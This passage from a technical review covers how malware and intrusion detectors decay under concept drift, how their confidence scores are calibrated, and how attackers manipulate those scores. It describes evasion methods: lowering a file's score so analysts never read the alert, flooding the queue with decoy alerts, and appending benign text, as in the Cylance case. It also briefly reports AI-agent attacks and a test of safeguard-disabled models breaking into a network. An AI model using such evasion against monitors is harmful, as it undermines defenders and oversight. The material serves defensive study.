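flags a day. Tightening the limit to one day in ten thousand cuts them to 20, but an intruder can then stray somewhat further from normal behaviour without raising one. An intruder with a stolen password who works office hours and copies a few files a day may never produce a flag at all.

The flags are also hard to act on. A detector flags activity that deviates from its model, but the analyst needs to know whether that activity is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. If an accountant downloads forty times her usual volume of data, the cause may be theft or the end of the financial year, and the analyst cannot tell which from the statistics alone.

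Normal activity also changes. If the company adopts a new file-sharing program, thousands of people will look unusual to the detector at once. Engineers then have to rebuild the baseline from recent data, and the new baseline will include the behaviour of any intruder already inside the network.

The malware tests showed the same pattern. Guldemir and colleagues compared their model with CADE, an earlier tool for spotting unfamiliar samples. CADE flagged 96% of samples from unseen families, but on average about 36% of the samples it flagged came from known families. The newer model reduced that share to about 16% and flagged 84% of samples from unseen families. It also flagged 32% of later samples from known families, so a flag often meant that a known family had changed.

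Anomaly detection works where normal activity varies little, or where there is none, as on a decoy. Sommer and Paxson recommended keeping a detector's scope narrow for much the same reason.

Speed can also be a sign of an attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organisations to look for high-volume bursts of activity, which are typical of attacks by AI agents. A rule that flags such bursts needs no examples of the attack, but it will miss an intruder who works slowly.

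### Training on attacks that do not exist yet

Defenders might predict some changes to malware because they understand why its authors make them. Bošanský and colleagues give three reasons. A malware family that spreads quickly this month will probably spread next month. Malware authors copy successful methods from one another. Antivirus products often rely on simple patterns, which gives malware authors a reason to make the easiest change that avoids a match.

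The team tested two ways of adding predicted malware to the training data. One, adversarial training, slightly changes each number in a known malicious file's feature list in the direction that most increases the detector's error, then trains the detector on both the original and altered lists. This imitates a malware author who tweaks a program until it evades detection.

The other method used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained these to turn a malware family's samples from one period into samples like those of the next. A second generator had to convert the results back, which prevented the first from producing the same output every time. The researchers then applied the learned changes to current malware, and applied one family's changes to other families to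 imitate malware authors who copy one another.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on real files from the test period. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows the most that perfect prediction could achieve. The table shows the average change in recall, at a false-positive rate of about 1%, compared with a detector that received only ordinary retraining.

| Added to the training data | Public dataset, 2018, tested on the next month | Avast files, 2019, tested on the next week |
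|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of known malware | −0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Predicted future malware | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Real future malware | +5.9 points | +7.0 points |

Prediction captured between a fifth and a half of the possible gain. In the best week it added 13 points, but in the last week of the Avast test it tripled the false-positive rate. These figures come from the 21 families in each dataset that changed most, so the benefit across all malware would be smaller. The generated samples were only lists of features, and no one checked that a working program could have them. Because the method extends past trends, it is most useful against variants and cannot produce a technique that no family has used.

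Another approach is to try to learn from very few samples of a new threat, accepting that the first ones will get through. Guldemir and colleagues' model stores unfamiliar samples. Once ten of them form a tight group, it records the group's average position as a new family, without retraining, and assigns later samples to the nearest family.

Across the eight unseen families, this gave an average F1 of 0.85, with precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.77. The model rarely named a new family wrongly but often failed to recognise its members. Full retraining after at least 100 samples had accumulated raised the average F1 to 0.94, and the F1 for Vobfus rose from about 0.6 to 0.99. In a separate test with all eight unseen families at once, accuracy was 65% with one labelled example of each, 77% with ten and 78% with twenty.

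At the 200 new samples a day assumed in the earlier calculation of detection lag, ten samples arrive in just over an hour. An analyst still has to identify the group, but that is much less work than labelling thousands of files. The study leaves out two difficulties. All its files were malicious, whereas a real company's store of unfamiliar samples would also collect new legitimate software. The study also excluded packed programs, whose authors compress or encrypt the code to hide it.

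### Accuracy against robustness

Defenders who prepare for disguised attacks may become worse at catching ordinary ones. Hoffman calls this the trade-off between accuracy (performance on typical files) and robustness (performance on inputs altered to fool the model).

The conflict arises in the point system above, where the new ransomware scored 8. If its author pastes in text from a commercial program, the score falls by 5 points to 3, and the file passes. Hoffman describes a real case in which researchers took apart a commercial antivirus engine and found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with benign files. Adding those sequences to malware was enough to get it past the engine.

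A defender can remove the weakness with a monotonic classifier, which learns only signs of malice. Adding features to a file then cannot lower its score. In the example, the −5 disappears and the disguised ransomware scores 8 again.

But the −5 for commercial text also helped prevent false alarms. A legitimate backup program also encrypts many files in a row. It scores −1 with its commercial text, but without that feature it scores 4 and the classifier blocks it. Engineers could raise the threshold to spare the backup program, but the classifier would then miss some real attacks. Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service ran three monotonic models alongside its other defences, which lets those defences make up for the lost accuracy.

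Hoffman warns that hardening a detector by training it on synthetic disguises may leave it more exposed to real ones if attackers behave differently. The Avast tests partly support this. Adversarial training made the models better at recognising artificially altered samples but did little to improve their detection of the next week's actual malware, and one version did up to three points worse than ordinary training.

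Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy, but the loss varies with the method, and Hoffman mentions newer forms that sacrifice less. Detection also depends on which customers a vendor tunes its model to protect. A vendor whose customers mostly face mass-produced malware will tune its model to that, but the same model may also be used to protect a government network against a tool built for that network alone.

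### AI-assisted attacks: faster, cheaper and familiar

All of this matters less if attackers rarely do anything new. The best evidence that they rarely do comes from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. Many of these programs were written for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. They made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also so noisy that they are easy to detect. Basic security practice would have prevented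 nearly all of them.

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports from the NCSC's annual review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. NCSC analysts had earlier forecast that until 2027 AI would mostly improve existing attack methods rather than create new ones, and so far the forecast has held.

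This is strong evidence against the idea that defenders face a stream of unprecedented attacks and are helpless to stop them, but it covers only the attacks the agency knew about. The count leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, which are the kind a truly new method would produce.

A detector can also miss an attack that exploits a known weakness. An AI agent can attack an old flaw with code it wrote a minute earlier, and a classifier trained on older code may or may not generalise to it. Misuse of valid accounts is among the most familiar attack routes, and labelled examples are plentiful, but a login with a stolen password can look exactly like a login by the account's owner.

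Attacks may not stay familiar. The NCSC warned that future frameworks may favour stealth. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In every completed run, the models broke into a hardened simulated network by routes that the designers had not planted. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

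For now, recognising these attacks may be easier than responding to them. Help Net Security reports that an AI-driven intrusion can go from first access to stolen data in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. He recommends that organisations remove services, plugins and credentials they do not strictly need, which protects them whether or not a detector recognises the attack.

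## Model drift and how fast detectors decay

A trained detector catches new attacks because they resemble old ones. That resemblance fades as developers change their software and criminals change their methods, so a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate. Model drift, which research papers usually call concept drift, is the loss of fit that occurs when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Time decay is the measured fall in performance in the months after training.

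### Three ways the data can change

Write x for the features of a file or event and y for its label, malicious or benign. A detector learns from the joint distribution P(x, y), the frequency of every combination of features and label, which splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), equals P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is how common an input is and P(y | x) gives the chance that an input with those features is malicious. It also equals P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y) gives the share of attacks. Drift can therefore come from a change in the inputs, in the share of attacks, or in the chance that a given input is malicious.

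Suppose a detector for Android phones flags every app that asks for permission to send text messages, because a common fraud is texting premium-rate numbers. Out of 1,000 apps, 100 ask for the permission, and 80 of those are malicious. Another 20 malicious apps don't ask for it. The table shows how three changes affect this detector, per 1,000 apps.

| What changes | Malicious apps flagged | Malicious apps missed | Benign apps flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
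|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Inputs: people install fewer texting apps and more games | 40 | 21 | 10 | 80% | 66% | 0.72 |
| Share of attacks: app stores remove half of the malware | 40 | 10 | 21 | 66% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Meaning: criminals turn from premium texts to stealing bank passwords | 30 | 70 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |

When people switch to games, each kind of app is as risky as before, but more of the malware is in apps that the detector doesn't flag. When the stores clean up, the detector catches the same proportion of malware, but a larger share of its alerts are false. Both changes lower its F1 somewhat. The move to bank passwords lowers it far more, because the chance that an app without the permission is malicious rises from about 2% to 7%, and the detector's rule now misses most malware.

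Strictly, concept drift is only a change in meaning. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites Gama and others, who define it as a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the label. Malware researchers usually use the term for all three changes, partly because they tend to happen together. In the last row of the table, for example, the number of apps that ask for the permission also falls, from 100 to 50.

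### Ordinary software change and deliberate disguise

Malware can drift without anyone trying to fool a detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) repeats earlier work in listing three causes of drift. Malware authors fix bugs and add functions. Their files also change when they install a new compiler, the program that turns source code into a working file, or a new version of a library. And some authors disguise their files on purpose by compressing or encrypting the code. For example, *LAMDA* describes an Android trojan called SoumniBot that obscures its manifest, the file in which an app lists its components and permissions.

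Legitimate software also changes, because Google updates Android's programming interfaces and developers adopt new frameworks. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared the apps of each year from 2014 to 2025 with those of 2013 and found that legitimate apps had changed more than malware. The difference was greatest in the record of which functions inside an app call which others.

However, Kalný and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Theo Chow and others, which traced a detector's mistakes on Android apps to particular malware families and found that legitimate apps had very little effect on performance. Legitimate apps can change a great deal without causing errors if they still score well below the decision threshold, while a small change in a malicious app that scored just above the threshold can make the detector miss it.

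Ordinary change is not directed at a detector, so it is about as likely to help the detector as to harm it. An attacker who tests files against the detector will keep only the changes that harm it.

### Why random tests hide decay

Researchers have usually tested detectors by cross-validation, the random splitting that inflated the results in Miller and colleagues' study. In the ten-fold version, they train on nine tenths of the data and test on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. Suppose a malware family with 50 samples first appears in the last month of the data. In each round, the detector trains on about 45 of those samples and is tested on the other five, which are close relatives. In real use, it would have had no samples of the family to learn from when the family first appeared.

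A test can also overstate a classifier's accuracy when the malware and the benign apps come from different years. The classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by detecting calls to functions that Android did not yet have when the malware was written. It will then score well despite having learned little about what makes an app malicious.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much these flaws matter. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and kept the share of malware near 10%, because estimates of the share on Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They then tested two well-known detectors. Drebin adds up weights for features such as permissions and suspicious function calls, like the point system in the earlier ransomware example. MaMaDroid learns patterns in the order in which an app's functions call each other.

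With ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. The detectors mostly failed by missing malware. Drebin's recall averaged 0.48 over the two years and MaMaDroid's 0.20, while precision stayed at about 0.75 for both.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the test data can hide the same decay. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a version on data that was 90% malware and tested it on later data. When the test data was also 90% malware, its F1 was 0.96, so it seemed hardly to have decayed. When the test data was 10% malware, the same model's F1 was 0.30, because precision falls with the base rate.

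TESSERACT therefore requires all the training data to be older than all the test data, malware and benign files to come from the same period, and the test data to contain a realistic share of malware. Miller and colleagues also require the training labels to have existed on the training date. The TESSERACT tests did not meet this condition because they used mature labels throughout, so the detectors might have done worse in real use.

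### Area under time

Two detectors can have the same average F1 on a two-year test even though one starts well and collapses while the other stays mediocre throughout. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend computing the score separately for each month and plotting the curve. To compare detectors they also condense the curve into one number, the area under time (AUT). For a measure f, such as F1, in N successive periods,

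AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

Each term is the average of two neighbouring months. If a detector's monthly F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the three terms are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and

AUT = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6.

AUT measures a detector's average performance over time, not how fast it decays. A detector with an F1 of 0.6 every month has an AUT of 0.6 even though its performance never drops, and only a detector with a perfect F1 throughout can reach 1. Anyone deciding when to retrain therefore needs the curve of F1 over time.

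Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that AUT gives every period equal weight, however few files it contains. If the four months in the example brought 100, 100, 100 and 700 files, the average weighted by files would be 0.42 instead of 0.6. *EXE-Bench* uses the weighted average in its own tests. It is the better guide to how many files a detector gets right, but the number of files in a month may depend more on how people collected them than on what attackers did.

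### Four years without retraining

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and tested detectors trained on apps from 2014 on apps from the next four years. They dropped MaMaDroid, which had performed poorly, and compared Drebin with a neural network that reads the same features. Over the 48 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for the network, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation.

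Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. It was much less regular over shorter periods, starting the third year at 0.31, recovering to 0.55 late in the fourth, and falling to 0.14 in the last three months. A detector can recover without retraining if older kinds of malware come back into circulation, and it can decline sharply in a single quarter if a new family dominates. A team that concludes from one good quarter that its model has stopped decaying may be wrong.

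Drebin's AUT for the first three months was 0.75, already ten points below the cross-validation score. Some of the apparent decay is therefore present from the first day, since it comes from new families that a random split would have included in the training data.

The longer test changed two earlier conclusions. The 2018 study had found that the neural network aged better than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 over two years, but this advantage disappeared over four years. Precision, which had held up for two years, dropped noticeably in the third. Drebin raised 596 false alarms in the first two years and 2,605 in the next two, although the later period had fewer than twice as many test apps. This suggests that changes in legitimate software take longer to affect detectors, and that a two-year study can miss the effect.

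### Decay by data, features and model

The 2026 studies all find that detectors decay, but at very different speeds. The first figure for each detector in the table comes from data close to its training data, and the second from later data.

| Detector | Training data | Later test data | F1 at first | F1 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, Android (Kan and colleagues) | 2014 | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 (AUT) |
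| Decision trees on features of the app file, Android (Kamol and colleagues) | 2013 | 2018–2025 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Decision trees on features chosen by experts, Windows (Ponte and colleagues) | 2017 and earlier | 2019–2022 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, Windows (Ponte and colleagues) | 2017 and earlier | 2019–2022 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Windows files seem to drift more slowly than Android apps. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows files from early 2017 and tested it over the next 21 months, for an AUT of 0.80. They suggest this is because Windows changes less often than Android. But the result is hard to interpret because the choice of files may have biased it in opposite directions. They counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which selects malware that is easy to recognise. The people who built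 the data set had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 files, which caused some of the drop in performance at the start of that year.

Decay can be slower still. *AsmRAG* (2026) introduces a detector that looks up known programs with similar machine code and has a language model compare them. On Windows files from June 2023 to December 2024, its F1 fell from 0.968 in the first four months to 0.951 in the last seven, while a conventional classifier's fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The paper's explanation is that new variants keep the malicious logic of older ones after their surface features have changed. That is plausible, but the new detector's developers made the comparison, and most users of the conventional classifier would not be concerned by a loss of four points in eighteen months.

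The choice of model matters at least as much as the platform. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 Windows files, set the thresholds to flag 1% of benign files where possible, and tested the detectors on 125,921 files dated from 2019 to 2022. MalConv was the second-best model on the initial test, but 20 others beat it on the later files. The decision trees, which use expert-designed features, stayed ahead throughout. A high score just after training is therefore only a rough guide to which detector will last.

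Part of the fall in that study may be due to a change of source rather than time, because the later files came from a different collection with only seven malware families. The dates are also uncertain, because the team took them from a field inside each file that malware authors can forge, and could only discard impossible values. Kalný and colleagues had to exclude about 10% of their files because the dates conflicted with other records. Some malware in one Android data set is dated January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

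Features also age at different rates. Kamol and colleagues built three descriptions of each of 858,859 apps, from its file, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the network of calls between its functions. Decision trees trained on apps from 2013 and tested on apps from 2018 to 2025 reached an F1 of 0.36 with file features, 0.30 with the call network, and 0.25 with sandbox behaviour. This order is surprising because sandbox behaviour is often thought to be harder for attackers to change. It may reflect changes in sandbox reports over the twelve years. The sandbox model was also the weakest at the outset, with an F1 of 0.85.

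Combining the three descriptions raised the F1 for those years to 0.48. This slightly overstates the method's performance, because it comes from the combination that did best on the test data. Agreement between separate models for the three descriptions also fell, from 0.77 in 2014 to slightly below zero in 2024, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

These F1 scores understate how well the old models could still rank malicious apps above benign ones. Kamol and colleagues also report the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. For the decision trees on file features, it fell from 0.98 in 2014 to an average of 0.84 for 2018 to 2025, a much smaller drop than the one in F1. The aged model still put apps in roughly the right order, but its threshold was no longer in the right place.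 Moving the threshold would recover some of the loss, but not most of it in a SOC, where benign events outnumber attacks by thousands to one and keeping false alarms down takes a much better ordering.

### Families that change and families that don't

An average over all malware hides large differences between families. Kalný and colleagues took the six largest families in *EMBER2024* and trained small decision trees to separate each one from benign files. They trained a new tree every two months and tested it on data from the following two months. For four families (xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu), accuracy stayed around 98%. For wacatac, it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year despite the retraining.

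The trees used only ten features, so a larger model might have done better on wacatac. The results for the four stable families are still informative, because even a very simple model kept recognising them. Kalný and colleagues also mention a 2012 study that found no significant drift in the malware families it followed, though it covered few families and used only features of the files. A SOC's detector may have steady overall recall while failing badly on one family, and the average doesn't help if attackers are using that family against the organisation.

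Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, studied the narrower task of telling five Android malware families apart. The best kind of model averaged 84% accuracy when they trained it once on the earliest samples. When they trained new models on each successive batch of 50 samples, the four kinds of model averaged between 93% and 97%. They had too few samples to set any aside for tuning, so they tuned the models on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound. The gap between the two approaches is probably more reliable than either figure, since both approaches were tuned this way.

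The clearest case of a detector that kept performing well is a classifier for malicious PDFs. Kan and colleagues trained it on four weeks of files from 2012 and tested it on the next ten weeks, where its AUT was 0.97. Malicious PDFs often rely on embedded code, which gives a classifier a stable feature to detect, and the format changes slowly. But ten weeks is too short to show much decay, as Kan and colleagues acknowledge. Drebin's curve was also fairly flat over its first nine months.

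### What happens in commercial products

None of these studies measured a commercial product in use, which would be difficult for an outsider to do. Tests that take their labels from antivirus verdicts can show a research model becoming less accurate over time, but they can't reveal malware that the whole industry has stopped recognising. Vendors have better evidence from customer reports and their own investigations, but they have commercial reasons not to publish it.

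The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Bošanský and colleagues' study of Avast's files, where a network retrained every week generally caught more than 95% of the next week's malware. Monthly retraining on every app also helped Kan and colleagues' Android detectors, raising the AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for the neural network, close to the cross-validation scores. Both results assume that correct labels arrive immediately, which they don't. The monthly retraining required 201,490 labels over the four years.

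A fall from 0.85 to 0.50 is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in a product whose maker updates it every week. The short-term loss is a better guide, and in the Android tests it was about ten points of F1 in the first quarter. A product should lose less than that because it also has lists of known files, sandboxes and cloud checks to catch what its classifier misses. Microsoft relied on those other parts to handle Bad Rabbit.

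Some features of the academic tests, however, make detectors look better than they would in practice. Researchers leave out hard files that antivirus products disagree about, which made up about 13% of the apps in the archive that Pendlebury and colleagues used. The malware share of 10% is also far higher than the share of attacks among the events in a SOC, so a small rise in false alarms, like Drebin's in its third year, would do much more harm in a SOC.

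The long decay curves better describe systems that are seldom updated. A company that trains its own classifier on its own alerts may leave it in place for a year or more because the person who built it has moved on. A computer rarely connected to the internet runs whatever model it last received. For such systems, the figures of Kan and Kamol and their colleagues are a reasonable warning, at least for malware. Pendlebury and colleagues thought their method would apply to other areas of security but wanted experiments before anyone drew conclusions about them. Detectors of suspicious logins or fraudulent emails could decay at quite different rates.

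## Confidence scores and attacks that change them

Drift makes both a detector's verdicts and its confidence scores unreliable. Analysts cannot read every alert, so a SOC uses the scores to decide which alerts they see. An attacker who lowers a score far enough may escape notice even when the detector has correctly classified the file as malware.

### What the scores decide

A SOC can sort its queue so that analysts read the highest-scoring alerts first. It can also automatically close alerts that score below a low threshold and block or escalate those that score above a high one. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes scanners that quarantine any file whose risk exceeds a set threshold until an analyst has checked it. Bad Rabbit ran because its first score was below a threshold like this.

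A detector's malware score is the probability it assigns to a file being malicious. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the verdict it reached, so a file with a malware score of 3% receives a benign verdict with 97% confidence.

Sorting alerts by confidence score requires only that real attacks score higher than harmless events. A fixed threshold for blocking, such as 90%, makes sense only if the detector is also well calibrated, meaning that its scores match its accuracy, so verdicts scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

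### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard way to estimate it. Researchers sort N verdicts into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct:

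ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, acc_b is the share that were correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 verdicts from a new detector and 1,000 from the same detector a year later.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct when new | Correct a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
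| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 76% |

When the detector is new, its ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 percentage points. A year later the scores look the same, but the ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 21 points. Wrong verdicts in the most confident group have risen from 50 to 120, and a SOC that acts automatically on scores above 90% will act on all of them.

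A low ECE does not guarantee a useful queue. The new detector is right 77% of the time overall. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 77%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would no longer separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. Herzog and colleagues make this point and add that a correction that preserves the order of the scores neither improves nor worsens the ranking. Many standard recalibration methods preserve the order.

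### Why drifted data gets confident wrong scores

A classifier's confidence usually reflects how far an input lies from the decision threshold, which is a poor guide to whether the training data contained anything similar. In the earlier point system, the new password thief scored 1 against a threshold of 4 because the training data contained no password theft. A common formula for converting points to probabilities, 1 / (1 + e^(4 − points)), gives it a malware score of about 5%. The detector would class it as benign with 95% confidence because it had no evidence either way.

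Scores also become inaccurate when the share of attacks changes. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files gives a file a malware score of 90%. In the training data, nine out of ten files with that score were malicious. If only 1% of files in real use are malicious, about 8% of files with that score will be malicious. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists this shift among the possible explanations for confident wrong predictions. Engineers can estimate the new share without labels and correct the scores. But the correction assumes that malicious and benign files each still look as they did in training, and drift breaks that assumption.

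Recalibrating on old data can make confidence scores worse. In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Android apps, leaving out one of four types of malware, and then tested it on the missing type. They measured the scores by log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. Recalibrating on the known types cut the loss on those types from 0.50 to 0.43 but raised it on the missing types from 0.76 to 0.93. The study is small, and its detector was already failing on the missing types, with only 58% accuracy on a balanced test.

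Herzog and colleagues ran a much larger test on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They updated ten classifiers every month with 400 new labels and compared 16 ways of scoring confidence. They checked how many of each month's errors were among the 400 apps with the most uncertain scores, since an analyst with a fixed budget would look there. Picking apps at random would have found 11.7% of the errors, while picking them by score found between 17% and 31%, depending on the scoring method.

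Some scores were least reliable for the most confident verdicts. With the distance measure from CADE, the tool for spotting unfamiliar samples, 16.8% of the most confident 1% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. A neural network using Drebin's features did much better, with errors in only 3.9% of its most confident quarter of verdicts. A SOC therefore cannot assume that its own confidence scores remain informative under drift, although some can.

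Herzog and colleagues also tested rejection, in which a detector declines to decide on an uncertain case and passes it to a person. They set each threshold so that it would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month on past data. For nine of the 16 scores, F1 on the remaining verdicts fell, because the detector rejected correct detections faster than it rejected mistakes. One classifier lost 13 points with one score and gained 4 with another, although its verdicts were identical. Another classifier sent analysts 23.6% of all apps, twice the planned share. These results cover only Android apps and ordinary drift, and on three older datasets the monthly decline in F1 was mild or absent.

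### Attacks on the verdict and attacks on the score

Evasion usually means changing a malicious input until the detector classes it as benign. A score-only attack changes the confidence score but not the verdict. For example, lowering a file's malware score from 93% to 30% would change the verdict to "benign", but lowering it to 62% would leave the verdict as "malicious", so the number of correct verdicts would not change.

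Researchers developed score-only attacks mainly between 2020 and 2024, and mostly on image classifiers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation. It pushes inputs that the model classifies correctly towards the decision boundary, which lowers their confidence, and pushes misclassified inputs away from it, which raises theirs. For an image x, the attack looks for a small change δ that solves:

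minimise s × confidence(x + δ), while the verdict stays the same and no pixel changes by more than ε

The sign s is +1 if the original verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. Accuracy stays the same because no image crosses the boundary.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the attack left the accuracy of one model, EfficientNet, unchanged at 77.67%. But it raised the error rate among the model's most confident predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off, from 6.9% to 30.1%, even though the attackers had no access to the model's internals. With full access and smaller changes to the images, nearly all of the model's most confident fifth of predictions were wrong.

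The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is hard at scale. This difficulty matters less in security, because a malware author knows that his own file is malicious.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks with simpler aims, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. An over-confidence attack makes a model look sure of everything, so people trust predictions they should check. An under-confidence attack makes it look unsure of everything, so people do needless extra work or disregard its output.

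*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) turned these aims into four attacks. The under-confidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The over-confidence attack minimises 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. The maximum miscalibration attack, like Galil and El-Yaniv's, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. The random attack moves each score to an arbitrary target, which does slightly less damage but produces more natural-looking scores. The table gives results for a network that sorted small images into 100 classes with 88.1% accuracy, which none of the attacks changed.

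| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.05 |
| Over-confidence | nearly 100% | 0.12 |
| Under-confidence | 47% | 0.54 |
| Random | 51% | 0.56 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50% | 0.61 |

The over-confidence attack had little effect because the network's confidence scores were already high and its predictions were usually correct. The attack would do more harm to a detector weakened by drift.

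Obadinma and colleagues also found that tools for spotting manipulated images worked less well on these attacks. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one tool scored 100 at telling ordinary attacks from clean images, but only 70 on the under-confidence version. Another tool fell only from 99.8 to 90.2, so these attacks can still be detected.

The four categories matter less for a malware detector because it has only two verdicts. An attacker nearly always wants to lower their file's malware score. This is an under-confidence attack if the detector's verdict is malicious and an over-confidence attack if the verdict is benign. An evasion attempt that fails to change the verdict can therefore still work as an unintended score-only attack.

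### An alert that nobody reads

Suppose a detector raises 1,010 alerts a day, as in the earlier base-rate example, and analysts can read only the 100 with the highest scores. One real attack has a malware score of 93% and ranks 80th, so an analyst reads it. The attacker then alters the file so that its score drops to 62%. The file still triggers an alert because the detector's threshold is 50%, but it now ranks 400th, so no analyst reads it.

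| | Malware score | Verdict | Place in queue | Does an analyst read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 93% | Malicious | 80th | Yes |
| Attack with a lowered score | 62% | Malicious | 400th | No |
| Original attack behind 320 harmless events | 93% | Malicious | 400th | No |

The alert does not move up the next day either, because about 1,010 new alerts arrive and hundreds of them outrank it. The detector flags the attack in all three rows, so its recall is the same in each. To notice the loss, the SOC would have to measure how many attacks appear among the 100 alerts that analysts read.

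The last row shows the reverse case, in which the attacker leaves his own file unchanged and causes 320 harmless events that score above 93%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows that the techniques needed for this exist. It reports that altering harmless Windows programs so that detectors would class them as malware was about as effective as disguising malware as harmless.

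Both tactics have weaknesses. Hundreds of similar alerts are easy to notice, and analysts can treat them as one incident. An intrusion tends to produce several alerts from different sensors, and the attacker would have to push all of them down the queue. If the SOC also ranks alerts by how important the affected machine is, a low-scoring alert on a critical server may still get attention.

Reading some alerts at random is unlikely to catch a particular low-ranked alert. If analysts used ten of their 100 reviews on random picks from the 920 alerts below the top 90, they would have about a 1% chance of reading the one in 400th place. Random reviews are more useful for estimating how many real attacks are ranked too low for analysts to read.

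### Cylance and Proofpoint, 2019

In two documented cases from 2019, researchers manipulated the scores of commercial security products. One involved the antivirus engine in Hoffman's account of disguised malware, made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a legitimate program that the model strongly favoured made the engine give benign scores to most of several hundred malicious files. The text did nothing when the files ran, so the malware still worked. Cylance replied that the method bypassed only one component of the product and only in some circumstances, and it issued a fix.

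The researchers had direct access to the product, so they could study how it reached its scores. An attacker can learn much more from a score than from a verdict, because the score shows whether a change has helped even when the file is still classed as malicious.

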